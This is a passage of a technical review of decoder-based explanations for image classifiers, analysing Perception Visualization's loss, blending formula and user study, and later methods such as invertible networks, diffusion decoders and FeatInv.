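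where $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Take a window of black and white stripes in equal parts, coded 0 and 1. With the usual constants, a perfect copy scores 1, a copy with half the contrast scores 0.80, and a flat grey window scores 0.004. The index therefore penalizes a decoder for washing a pattern out. It doesn't help when the decoder is unsure where the stripes are, because a perfect pattern shifted by one stripe scores about −1, even worse than grey.

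The third term runs the reconstruction back through the encoder and measures how far its features are from those of the photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox used this kind of feature term in 2016. In Perception Visualization, the features come from the classifier under study.

Giulivi and colleagues make the three weights add up to one so that changing their balance doesn't also change the overall size of the loss. But the weights alone are a poor guide to how much each term matters. They define the pixel error as a sum over all the colour values. If the average squared error were 0.02, the sum would be about 3,000 per photograph, while the three SSIM values can total at most 3. Unless the software averages the squared errors, the SSIM term would have almost no influence.

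Giulivi and colleagues include the feature term to stop the decoder from simply restoring the input whether or not the prediction was correct. But a perfect copy of the photograph has the same features as the photograph, so it minimizes all three terms. The feature term matters only when the decoder cannot produce a perfect copy. It then favours pictures that the classifier processes in the same way as the original over pictures that merely have similar pixels.

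So any mistaken content in a reconstruction has to come from the decoder filling in something missing or ambiguous in the features. Giulivi and colleagues expect a reconstruction to resemble the input when the prediction is correct and the mistaken class when it is wrong. This works for errors that arise in the encoder, but an error can also arise later, in the weights that turn the features into scores. In the toy case of fur and woven texture, "cat" scores 10 and "laundry basket" scores 7. Raising the basket's weight for weave from 2 to 3 lifts its score to 15, which changes the label but not the features, so the decoder would produce the same image for the correct label and the wrong one.

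Giulivi and colleagues tried adding an adversarial loss as a fourth term, which might have made the pictures sharper. They found no benefit and attributed this to the size of the latent space and its many zeros. Their reconstructions are about as good as those that Dosovitskiy and Brox obtained without an adversarial term. They are still rather unclear, which affected the user study but also means that a vague patch is still a sign of uncertainty.

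### Blending the map with the reconstruction

The final picture $p_c$ for a class $c$ combines the reconstruction with the saliency map $m_c$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

$$p_c=(1-m_c)+m_c\,y$$

Colour values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Where the map is 0, the result is white, and where it is 1, the reconstruction appears unchanged. For a pixel with $m_c=0.8$ and $y=0.5$, the result is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, slightly lighter than the decoder's grey. The formula works with any saliency method, not only Grad-CAM.

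White appears in such a picture both where the map is 0 and where the reconstruction itself is white, so a white sheep in the most important region looks the same as a region that didn't matter. Greys are ambiguous too, since the value 0.6 also results from a black pixel ($y=0$) with $m_c=0.4$. A user who sees only $p_c$ can't separate the two causes, but printing the map and the reconstruction next to it would solve the problem.

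The formula has a further consequence for the photograph that opens the paper, in which the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "laundry basket" are essentially the same. Giulivi and colleagues describe Perception Visualization as class-discriminative. The reconstruction $y$ doesn't depend on the class, however, so the pictures for two classes $a$ and $b$ differ only through their maps:

$$\lvert p_a-p_b\rvert=\lvert m_a-m_b\rvert\,(1-y)\le\lvert m_a-m_b\rvert$$

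If the two maps are nearly identical, the two perception visualizations are at least as similar. The method could show a user that the features still contain something cat-like, which the map alone can't do. It couldn't show which part of that content supports "cat" and which supports "laundry basket". Giulivi and colleagues list class-dependent decoding as future work.

### The neon sign and the second chair

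Most of the paper's examples are classifier mistakes. In one, the classifier labels a photograph of a neon sign as a television. Grad-CAM highlights the sign, and the decoded image shows a rectangular object that resembles a TV screen. PASCAL VOC has no category for neon signs, so a list of labels would not have revealed the confusion. Giulivi and colleagues suggest that the training set may contain too few neon signs and that a developer could add some. In two similar mistakes, a black and white object in water resembles a boat in the reconstruction, and an orange shape resembles a bus.

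The explanation of the neon sign is plausible, but a decoder trained on many televisions and few or no neon signs will tend to draw any glowing rectangle as a television. The features may contain only "bright" and "rectangular", which could still explain why the classifier confused the two. The Perception Visualization paper suggests adding neon signs to the training set but does not test whether this removes the error. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar test when they retrained their classifier of doctors and nurses on balanced pictures.

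In another example, the network correctly labels a photograph "chair." The photograph shows a chair at the bottom and a table, and the Grad-CAM map for "chair" covers both. The reconstruction shows a second chair in place of the table. Giulivi and colleagues conclude that the table fooled the network, which would explain why the map extends over it. The map and the decoded image support each other here, though they are not fully independent because both come from the same last layer. Alternatively, the decoder may have learned to draw chair-like shapes near tables because chairs often stand there. Covering the real chair and checking whether the "chair" score stays high would help show whether the table contributes to it.

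The second chair is also a partial exception to the general rule that a correct prediction comes with a reconstruction that resembles the input. Its label is correct, but part of the reconstruction is wrong. A discrepancy between the photograph and the reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong.

### Guessing the classifier's answer

Giulivi and colleagues tested the method by measuring simulatability, which is how often people shown an explanation correctly guess what the model predicted. They modelled their survey on a 2020 user study of saliency maps by Alqaraawi and colleagues. They recruited graduate students through university mailing lists for machine learning courses. A web application assigned the students in turn to one of two versions of the survey, which differed only in whether the explanations were Grad-CAM maps or perception visualizations.

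Each version began with an introduction to the method and then showed 30 photographs with their explanations. For each photograph, participants chose among five answers: the model's top prediction, three other labels and "I just can't tell". The other labels were objects in the photograph, with random categories added if there were fewer than three. The classifier had been right about 16 of the photographs and wrong about 14, and participants never learned which. For the 14 errors, Giulivi and colleagues used only photographs in which the classifier had missed every true label, so the test excluded partial mistakes, such as finding the dog but overlooking the sofa.

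Ninety-eight people finished the survey, 58 with Grad-CAM and 40 with Perception Visualization. When the network's prediction was wrong, participants guessed it in 8.3 per cent of cases with Grad-CAM and 35.0 per cent with Perception Visualization. Grad-CAM users did better on correct predictions, guessing 95.9 per cent of them compared with 75.5 per cent for Perception Visualization. Mann-Whitney rank tests gave p-values of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for both differences, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance variation between participants.

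The table compares these results with three simple ways of answering. Its figures are based on the assumption that, when the model was right, anyone who names an object they can see will pick the model's label. The Grad-CAM group's 95.9 per cent supports this. The last column weights the two sets of photographs by their sizes, 14 and 16.

| Way of answering | Model wrong (%) | Model right (%) | All 30 (%) |
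|---|---|---|---|
| Always name a visible object | 0 | 100 | 53 |
| Always guess among the four labels | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Guess a third of the time, otherwise name a visible object | 8 | 75 | 44 |
| Grad-CAM group | 8.3 | 95.9 | 55.0 |
| Perception Visualization group | 35.0 | 75.5 | 56.6 |

The two groups did about equally well over all 30 photographs. The 1.6-point gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2 points if a participant's scores on the two kinds of photograph are independent. The Grad-CAM group's results were close to the first row, which suggests that most people looked at the photograph and either ignored the map or found nothing in it that contradicted what they saw.

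With these accuracies, Perception Visualization users would be correct more often overall than Grad-CAM users only if the classifier were wrong more than 43 per cent of the time. In the survey, it was wrong 47 per cent of the time. For a classifier that is right nine times out of ten, Grad-CAM users would be correct in 87 per cent of cases and Perception Visualization users in 71 per cent. Giulivi and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of explanation outside debugging, but did not test the combination.

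The 35 per cent matters most for debugging, where the photographs of interest are all ones the classifier got wrong. But a data scientist debugging a classifier already knows what it predicted. Guessing the prediction is a proxy for whether the picture helps to find the cause of the error, which is harder to measure.

### What the 35 per cent can and can't establish

The decoded images evidently gave people some information about the classifier's mistakes, because guessing alone doesn't explain the group's 35.0 per cent on the errors. Someone who guessed every time would score 25 per cent on both the errors and the correct predictions, and 25 is more than three standard errors below 35.0. The third row of the table is a fairer comparison, because it matches the group's 75.5 per cent on correct predictions. Guessing at that rate would have produced only 8 per cent on the errors.

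That information could have been less specific than "the model saw a television". A participant might notice that the reconstruction doesn't look like the photograph and conclude that the model was wrong. If one of the four labels names an object visible in the photograph, ruling it out leaves three, and a blind guess among those is right a third of the time. If two labels name visible objects, the chance rises to half. A group could reach 35 per cent largely by recognizing errors and guessing among the rest, without identifying anything in the reconstruction. Counting how often participants chose each wrong answer would help distinguish recognition from guessing. If people recognized the television, they should have picked it much more often than the other labels for objects absent from the photograph.

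The pictures also didn't reliably show whether a prediction was suspect, which would still be useful to know. When the classifier was right, participants could have answered correctly by naming what they saw, but about a quarter of the answers were wrong. For some of these photographs, the unclear reconstruction apparently led people to think the classifier had predicted something else.

Giulivi and colleagues also conclude from the survey that the decoder hasn't merely learned to imitate the input, because otherwise people could not have guessed the network's wrong predictions. The result partly supports this. If the decoder had copied the photograph clearly, people would have named the visible object and failed, as the Grad-CAM group did. If the copy had been poor, some would have guessed, but guessing alone yields at most 25 per cent. The reconstructions must therefore have differed visibly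 between right and wrong predictions, although we can't tell from the survey how closely the difference follows the predicted class.

The uneven group sizes are another concern. Since the application assigned people in turn, about equal numbers must have started each version. Even if nobody left the Grad-CAM version, about 18 of some 58 people, or 31 per cent, left the Perception Visualization version before the end. Giulivi and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of the reconstructions put them off. Those who stayed may have been the ones who could understand the pictures. If the missing 18 had scored 8.3 per cent on the errors, like the Grad-CAM group, the average for Perception Visualization would fall from 35.0 to 26.7 per cent. If they had scored zero, it would fall to 24.1 per cent. In both cases, Perception Visualization would keep its advantage over Grad-CAM but lose its margin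 over blind guessing.

The participants also had more background than most people who might see such an explanation, and they judged one classifier, one decoder and 14 errors. The paper's standard errors measure variation between participants, not how much the result would change with another 14 photographs. A few easy photographs could account for much of the 35 per cent.

The most useful group to add would have been one that saw the reconstruction without the saliency map. If that group had done as well as the Perception Visualization group, the saliency map would have added nothing to the decoded image. It might even have done better, because the blend turns part of the reconstruction white. A group that saw only the photographs would have shown whether the Grad-CAM maps made any difference. Giulivi and colleagues predict how people would answer if an explanation were uninformative, and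 the Grad-CAM results fit that prediction, but they did not measure those answers directly.

### Simulatability when the explanation can't give away the answer

Some of these controls were already available. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran simulatability tests for classifiers of text and tabular data. They criticized earlier studies for showing people the explanation of the same item whose prediction they had to guess, since an explanation can then reveal the answer without improving anyone's understanding. For example, a program that displayed a stock picture of the predicted class would score 100 per cent in the survey by Giulivi and colleagues, for both right and wrong predictions, without showing why the classifier chose that class.

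Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but without explanations, then predicted the model's output for new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new items again. The change in accuracy measures what they learned from the explanations and could apply to other cases.

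In the counterfactual test, participants saw an item, its correct label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the item. They answered once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one. One item was a review saying that a film "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model rated as positive. The altered version changed "sucks" to "bothers" and replaced a few other words. One explanation showed that the positive rating was based on "funny" and "moment", which were both still in the altered version, so a participant could infer that the rating would stay positive.

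Both tests contained equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, and participants had to answer every question. Giulivi and colleagues used almost equal numbers, 16 and 14 photographs, but they let participants answer "I just can't tell". A confusing explanation can therefore score lower even if it would have made a forced guess more likely to be correct.

The study covered five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input and lists the most influential words or variables. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction. The prototype method shows the most similar known example. The decision boundary method changes the input in steps until the prediction flips, much like a latent traversal. The composite method shows all four together. Thirty-two undergraduates gave 2,166 answers. The table lists the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first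 two columns group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

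Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. The uncertainty is large, roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so Hase and Bansal caution that the study may have missed benefits from other methods.

None of these gains is close to the 26.7 points that separate Perception Visualization from Grad-CAM on wrong predictions. The comparison isn't direct, because the tasks, the data and the number of possible answers all differ. Much of the gap probably comes from the study design. Giulivi and colleagues showed the explanation next to the photograph it explained, and they compared it with Grad-CAM, which left people doing worse than guessing. A forward test would show students the neon sign with its decoded screen and later ask them, without any explanation, what the classifier would call a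 lit shop window. If their predictions improved, they would have learned something about the classifier that applies beyond that one photograph.

Hase and Bansal's result on composite explanations is relevant to the advice to show Grad-CAM and Perception Visualization together. People rated composite explanations among the best, but the explanations did not clearly improve accuracy. More generally, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of an explanation predict how well they do with it. For text, a rating one point higher went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This is a reason to give the measured guesses in the Perception Visualization survey more weight than confidence ratings, such as those from the two radiologists who judged latent shift.

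### The same features, a different decoder

Giulivi and colleagues trained a second decoder on different pictures to test whether the television in the decoded image comes from the classifier's features. If it does, it should still appear in the second decoder's image. They used 8,000 random photographs from ImageNet, about as many as the 8,077 from PASCAL VOC that they had used to train the classifier. Both decoders used the same encoder.

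Giulivi and colleagues print reconstructions of four photographs from both decoders. The features of a train are visible in both reconstructions of the first photograph, though less clearly with the ImageNet decoder. Dog-like features appear in the second and fourth, and in the second they are possibly even clearer with the ImageNet decoder. A TV monitor appears in both reconstructions of the third. They conclude that the latent representation largely determines the reconstructions and that a decoder can learn from a dataset with different categories.

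The conclusion rests on a visual comparison of four examples, without a score or judges unaware of the expected result. The two training sets also overlap in the subjects they show. ImageNet contains trains and televisions, and more than a hundred of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so both decoders could have learned to turn an ambiguous patch of fur into a dog. If part of the picture came from the training photographs, we would expect the ImageNet decoder to produce a clearer dog, as it did.

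Two decoders can also agree and both mislead. In the shoe example, if most boots in the training sets are dark, both decoders will draw the pale boot as dark, so their agreement is no evidence that the features contain darkness. A stricter test would be to remove all dogs from one decoder's training set and check whether something dog-like still appears. People who haven't seen the photographs could name the objects in the reconstructions. The classifier could also label the output of both decoders, which would give a percentage of agreement on thousands of pictures.

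The experiment also varies only the decoder. Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test for saliency maps varies the classifier instead, and it would also suit decoded images. If the television reflects what the classifier learned, it should disappear when the encoder has random weights and a new decoder is trained. The comparison would also need a reference autoencoder.

### Earlier decoders and later work

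Giulivi and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, their method is the first to explain images by inverting latent representations with a neural network. Earlier work contradicts this. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained networks to invert AlexNet's features in 2015, though their aim was to analyse representations in general. In 2020, Schneider and Vlachos presented ClaDec explicitly as an explanation method. Giulivi and colleagues cite the 2016 paper by Dosovitskiy and Brox as the model for their loss, but they do not cite ClaDec. They correctly note that HOGgles, which they consider perhaps the most relevant earlier work, had no trained decoder.

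Perception Visualization contributed the combination of a decoded image with a class-specific saliency map, and a survey in which people had to predict the classifier's output. No independent group appears to have repeated the survey.

The later work from the same group moves away from decoded images. In 2024, Giulivi and Boracchi, in *Explaining Multi-modal Large Language Models by Analyzing their Vision Perception*, turned to language models that accept pictures as well as text. They used LLaVA, which converts a photograph into 576 lists of numbers and passes these to a language model along with the user's question. To show what the model perceives, they replaced LLaVA's image encoder with the one from OWL-ViT, a detector that draws boxes around objects described in words. A small network $W$ translates between the two. With $E_I$ for the original encoder and $E_O$ for the new one, it learns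 by minimizing

$$\lVert E_I(x)-W(E_O(x))\rVert^2$$

The language model and the detector now work from the same representation, so an error in it can affect both. In one example, the model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture without a knife contains one, and the detector draws a box labelled "knife" around the region responsible. Like the decoded image that showed a screen in place of the neon sign, the labelled box shows both where the model perceived an object and what it took the object to be.

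The two outputs share an input but may rely on different parts of it. Giulivi and Boracchi therefore compute two gradients with respect to the shared representation, one for the word that the language model produces and one for the detector's score for a box. They compare the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. If the representation had only two numbers, and the gradients were (3, 4) for the word "cat" and (4, 3) for a box, the similarity would be 24/25 = 0.96. A box with the gradient (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0, and the method would treat it as irrelevant to the word. Each pixel of the saliency map gets the highest similarity of any box that covers it. Perception Visualization has no such test of which information an output uses, although this test is only local because a gradient describes the effect of very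 small changes.

The explanation applies to the rebuilt model, whose encoder differs from LLaVA's, whereas Perception Visualization leaves the classifier unchanged. The detector draws boxes rather than a picture, so it can't invent detail the way a decoder can. But the user has to supply the words to search for. A user could learn how strongly the model associates the neon sign with televisions and with shop windows, for example, only after thinking of both possibilities.

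## 2020 to 2026: sampling many images for one representation

Perception Visualization shows one decoded image for each photograph, which isn't enough to tell which details came from the features, because deep in a classifier many different pictures have nearly the same latent representation. A decoder trained on pixel error averages these pictures into a blur, and a decoder trained with a discriminator produces one of them. Since 2020, several groups have built decoders that generate a different image from the same representation each time they run. Properties that vary across these images are not determined by the representation, while those that stay the same may be.

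Constancy is weaker evidence than variation, as the shoe classifier shows. That classifier reads only a shoe's height $z$, while darkness $x_1$ has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.8 with height. If both are normally distributed, the darkness of shoes of height $z$ is

$$x_1=1.6z+1.2v,\qquad v\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where 1.2 is the square root of the variance that height leaves unexplained, 4 − 2.56 = 1.44. For a boot with $z=1$, a sampling decoder picks a new $v$ each time, and values of −1, 0 and 1 produce 0.4, 1.6 and 2.8. A user who sees boots of one height in several shades can correctly conclude that the features don't determine the shade.

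If the correlation were 0.99, though, the unexplained standard deviation would be only about 0.28, and nearly every boot would come out dark because of the training pictures rather than the classifier's features.

### Invertible networks

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, learn this kind of formula for real images. They first train an autoencoder on photographs, without the classifier. It compresses each picture into a code $u$, which has 128 numbers in their experiments on faces and animals. They then train an invertible network $t$, whose input one can compute exactly from its output. Given the classifier's representation $z$, it turns the code $u$ into a list $v$ of the same length, which is meant to hold only what $z$ leaves open:

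$$v=t(u\mid z),\qquad \ell=\tfrac12\lVert t(u\mid z)\rVert^2-\log\lvert\det\nabla t(u\mid z)\rvert$$

The loss $\ell$ omits a constant. For the shoes, $t$ could be $(x_1-mz)/s$ with two adjustable numbers $m$ and $s$, and the loss would be

$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac{x_1-mz}{s}\Big)^2+\log s$$

A huge $s$ would bring the first term close to zero, but the second term penalizes that. Averaged over all shoes, the loss is lowest at $m=1.6$ and $s=1.2$, the values in the formula above. To sample an image, the software draws $v$ from a normal distribution, runs $t$ backwards to get $u$, and decodes $u$ into an image.

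Rombach and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to compare their samples with images from Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder, on AlexNet's features for animals. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. At CONV5, the samples scored 23.6 and the decoder's images 25.2. The scores were 26.4 and 36.1 at FC8, and 27.4 and 352.6 at the network's final output. Sampling therefore helps most where the representation specifies least about the image. However, FID measures only how natural the images look as a set, not whether each one has the right features.

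Rombach and colleagues also drew 250 samples for each of 100 faces from several layers of FaceNet, a face-recognition network. The variation between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more at deeper layers, as it should in a network that recognizes people from any angle. Glasses stayed visible at every layer, even in the average of the samples. To test whether FaceNet used this information, they altered one attribute of a face at a time, ran FaceNet on the altered pictures and measured how much its output changed. The output was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses, so FaceNet may fail to recognize people who have put on glasses.

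Separating $z$ from $v$ also lets researchers change one and keep the other. In one example, an almost invisible change to a photograph made a ResNet-101 label a Siamese cat "mountain lion". Rombach and colleagues combined the $z$ of the manipulated photograph with the $v$ of the original and decoded the result. Since $v$ holds everything the features leave open, any difference from the original comes from the features. The decoded cat gradually turned into the wrong animal from layer to layer, which shows where in the encoder the mistake arises. A saliency map for "mountain lion" would at most highlight the cat, without showing this change.

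In another test, they sampled images from the last features of two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one trained on pictures whose texture an artistic filter had replaced. Samples from the ordinary network showed recognizable objects when the input was a patch of pure texture, but not when it was a filtered picture. The network trained on filtered pictures recognized the objects in them. If a saliency map marks an elephant's flank, such samples can indicate whether the features describe the elephant's shape or only its skin texture.

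The autoencoder encodes the whole picture in 128 numbers, so any detail lost in this code will be missing from every sample, even if the classifier retains it.

### A diffusion decoder for averaged features

Diffusion models removed the need for a small code. Such a model learns to clean up noisy pictures. During training, the software mixes a photograph $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_s$, where $s$ is the noise level, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, also give this network the latent representation $z$ of the photograph:

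$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_s,s,z)\rVert^2$$

To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Squared error still leads to averages, so the first estimate for a pixel that could be black or white is near grey. But the next step starts from a slightly clearer picture, in which the pixel may already be closer to black, and the estimate becomes darker. Different starting noise leads to different sharp images.

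Bordes and colleagues mainly studied self-supervised encoders, which train without labels, typically by giving similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. They used ResNet-50s and decoded the 2,048 numbers that remain after averaging over the grid. To check each generated image, they ranked 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by how close their features were to those of the image. The photograph whose representation was decoded should rank first. Its average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four self-supervised encoders. For a ResNet-50 trained on labels it was 5.65, so four or five other photographs were closer on average. Training on labels tends to move pictures of one category together, which probably makes this test harder for a classifier. Still, the samples are least faithful for the kind of network that saliency maps are usually used to explain.

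The samples from the classifier varied much more in appearance than those from the self-supervised encoders, especially in the background and the style of the object. Both kinds of network retained the object's size, whether the photograph was in colour, and the background's main colours, but not a vertical shift of the picture. It was unexpected that the self-supervised encoders kept so much, because their training encourages them to ignore changes in size and colour. Bordes and colleagues traced this to the projector, a small network that sits on top of the encoder during training and is then discarded. Samples from the projector's output varied far more than those from the encoder's, and the output appeared to have lost the background colours and the difference between colour and greyscale. A simple classifier trained on the projector's output was 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate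 than one trained on the encoder's.

These comparisons use a few samples per photograph. If an ear appears in all of $n$ independent samples, it could still be missing from up to $1-0.05^{1/n}$ of the possible images, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is 63 per cent for the three samples that Bordes and colleagues print in their test of altered photographs, 35 per cent for the seven in their comparison of encoders and projectors, and 1.2 per cent for the 250 samples per face from FaceNet. Showing variation takes fewer samples, since two clearly different pictures are enough.

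Averaged features also make the samples hard to use with a saliency map, because a sample may show the cat in a different place from the photograph.

### FeatInv: steering a frozen generator with the feature map

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) condition a diffusion model on the whole grid of features that a network such as ResNet-50 produces just before its averaging step. They start from MiniSD, which generates 256 by 256 pixel images from text, and keep its weights fixed. They train a ControlNet, a copy of some of MiniSD's blocks, whose outputs are added to those of the frozen blocks.

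1. The classifier turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell.
2. The software enlarges the grid to 32 by 32 cells by interpolation, and a small convolutional network reduces the 2,048 channels to 320, to fit MiniSD's internal format.
3. The ControlNet processes this grid and adjusts the frozen model at several layers. Its connecting layers start at zero, so training begins with an unchanged generator.
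4. Starting from random noise, the model produces an image in 50 steps. The text description is the same for every photograph and asks only for a high-quality, detailed and professional image.

Each classifier needs its own ControlNet, and training one took three passes through ImageNet, or 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors. Generating 10,000 images took about 12 hours on one processor, or 4.3 seconds per image, compared with 5 milliseconds for the 2015 decoder.

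In a preprint released in May 2025 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the same year, Neukirch and colleagues tested three classifiers. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, and SwinV2 is a vision transformer. They took ten validation photographs from each of the 1,000 categories, generated one image for each photograph, and computed the image's features. The table gives the median cell-by-cell cosine similarity between the feature grids of the photograph and the generated image. It also gives the percentage of generated images for which the classifier's top five predictions included the label it had predicted for the photograph, with the percentage for the top prediction alone in brackets. The generators in the last three rows received only the average over the photograph's feature grid, copied into every cell.

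| Features used | Cosine similarity | Label match, top five (top one) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, full grid | 0.40 | 87 (63) | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt, full grid | 0.61 | 94 (76) | 7.14 |
| SwinV2, full grid | 0.57 | 95 (81) | 11.56 |
| ResNet-50, averaged | 0.09 | 47 (22) | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt, averaged | 0.18 | 42 (18) | 31.01 |
| SwinV2, averaged | 0.14 | 47 (23) | 36.21 |

The images look far better than any earlier reconstruction. For ConvNeXt and SwinV2, they closely match the photograph's content, layout, colours and fine detail. For ResNet-50, the objects are usually right and in the right place, but colours and textures are often wrong. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the features themselves. The three classifiers also differ in training and in input size, which ranges from 224 to 384 pixels a side. A second ResNet-50 with a newer training procedure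 reached a cosine similarity of 0.50. The study lacked a reference autoencoder for each architecture, which would have helped separate these causes.

Neukirch and colleagues describe the agreement for ConvNeXt and SwinV2 as very good, but it looks less close when measured by distance. For two vectors of equal length, the length of their difference is $\sqrt{2-2\cos}$ times their own. That is 0.88 for a cosine similarity of 0.61 and 1.10 for 0.40, so the typical error for ResNet-50 is larger than the features. Unlike the loss in Perception Visualization, the training loss has no term that runs the classifier on the generated image and compares features.

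The label match points to the same weakness. An image with exactly the photograph's feature grid would always get the photograph's label, because the classifier computes its scores from that grid alone. ResNet-50's match of 63 per cent therefore means that more than a third of the images lack or add something that matters to the label. The figures for averaged features are low for a similar reason. ResNet-50's head uses only the averages, so an image that reproduced them would match every time. The generator evidently didn't follow them closely.

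If two samples differ in the shape of the ears, either the features do not specify that shape or the generator ignored what they contain. An additional test with SwinV2 shows how much the generator can contribute. When Neukirch and colleagues replaced the convolutional network in step 2 with a different design, the cosine similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.37 and the top-five match from 95 to 79 per cent, although the classifier and its features were the same. A user could reduce this problem by generating many images, running the classifier on each and keeping only those whose features are close to the photograph's.

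### What a matching label shows

A label match of 94 or 95 per cent suggests that the images show what the classifier perceived. Neukirch and colleagues also tested each set of images on the other two classifiers. In a separate test, they used images that MiniSD generated from the name of a category and its broader type, such as "a tench, which is a kind of cyprinid". The table gives the top-five match, with the top-one match in brackets.

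| Images generated from | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on ConvNeXt | Tested on SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 features | 87 (63) | 85 (60) | 87 (65) |
| ConvNeXt features | 92 (72) | 94 (76) | 95 (80) |
| SwinV2 features | 94 (77) | 95 (79) | 95 (81) |
| Category name only | 89 (68) | 92 (71) | 93 (72) |

The match can be higher when different classifiers supply the features and the label than when one classifier supplies both, which suggests that the images don't capture one classifier's particular view of a photograph. Images made from ConvNeXt's features match slightly better on SwinV2 than on ConvNeXt. ResNet-50's labels match more often on images made from SwinV2's features (77 per cent) than on images made from its own (63 per cent). This is probably because SwinV2's features allow a closer copy of the photograph, and any good classifier gives a close copy the same label as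 the original.

The last row shows that a match requires little information. Images generated from a category name alone get the right label about as often as the reconstructions do, and slightly more often for ResNet-50. The comparison isn't exact, because a generator given only a name can produce a typical example, while the reconstructions are based on real photographs, some of them difficult. Even so, a generator that extracted only the category from the features could achieve similar figures.

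Neukirch and colleagues present the results across classifiers as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable if the aim is to show that the images contain recognizable objects. Showing that an image reveals one classifier's perception would require photographs on which the classifiers disagree. Suppose that ConvNeXt labels a photograph "laundry basket" and SwinV2 labels it "cat". If both classifiers label the image generated from ConvNeXt's features "laundry basket", that image shows something that ConvNeXt's features contain but that SwinV2 did not detect in the photograph. If SwinV2 still labels the generated image "cat", the generator has mostly restored the photograph. The averages over 10,000 photographs would hide either result because they include many easy pictures on which all three classifiers agree.

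### FeatInv-Viz: reducing one concept

FeatInv can also decode edited features. Bordes and colleagues had tried this with averaged features. They took a photograph of a dog wearing clothes, found the features it most often shared with similar photographs, and set them to zero. The decoded images showed various clothes without a dog.

FeatInv-Viz, the version by Neukirch and colleagues, aims to show where in the picture a concept appears. It starts from an existing method that splits the features $\phi$ in each cell of the grid into a sum of components, one per concept and one for the remainder. To visualize concept $c$, the software shrinks its component to a quarter:

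$$\phi=\sum_i\phi_i,\qquad \phi'=\sum_{i\ne c}\phi_i+0.25\,\phi_c$$

It then decodes both versions from the same random seed, that is, from the same starting noise, and calculates how much each pixel's colour has changed:

$$\Delta=\sqrt{(R-R')^2+(G-G')^2+(B-B')^2}$$

For example, if a pixel goes from (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.4), it has changed by $\sqrt{0.09+0+0.16}=0.5$. The software repeats this with five seeds and takes the median for each pixel. If the five changes are 0.50, 0.45, 0.02, 0.55 and 0.48, the median is 0.48, so the one seed that barely changed the pixel has little effect. A change that appears with only two of the five seeds does not show up in the median. Neukirch and colleagues also tried enlarging a component, but this worked less well, possibly because it produced feature values outside the range the generator was trained on.

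For photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, ConvNeXt's features were split into three concepts. The resulting maps mainly marked the sky and background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves.

The usual way to locate a concept, much like the last step of Grad-CAM, is to compute the size of $\phi_c$ in each grid cell and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, which gives a diffuse patch. The FeatInv-Viz map has 256 by 256 separate values and follows the outline of the bird. But the classifier supplies only a coarse grid, and on a 7 by 7 grid each cell would cover about 37 by 37 pixels of such an image. The sharp outline is the edge of the generated bird and comes from the generator, which has learned where birds end and sky begins. The classifier may not have registered the edge that precisely. Neukirch and colleagues compare the two kinds of map by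 eye and give no score.

FeatInv-Viz attributes any difference between the two images in a pair to the edited features, since both images use the same seed. However, some of the pixels changed by the edit may not belong to the concept. A generator trained on photographs of buntings may redraw the branches when the bird fades, just as the latent traversals of earlier years changed the second pixel along with the first. Shrinking a random component of the same size would show how much of the picture changes after any edit. Unlike a saliency map, a FeatInv-Viz map shows how much the picture changes, and the method does not record the class score.

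Another experiment by Neukirch and colleagues supports the simple enlargement that Grad-CAM uses, although they criticize this enlargement as a strong assumption because each cell of a deep layer depends on a wide area of the photograph. When they replaced part of one photograph's feature grid with the corresponding part of another's, the decoded image changed mostly in that part of the frame, which they note fits well with simple enlargement. This result partly follows from their method, because step 2 enlarges the grid by interpolation before the generator receives it.

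### Ranking encoders and editing colours

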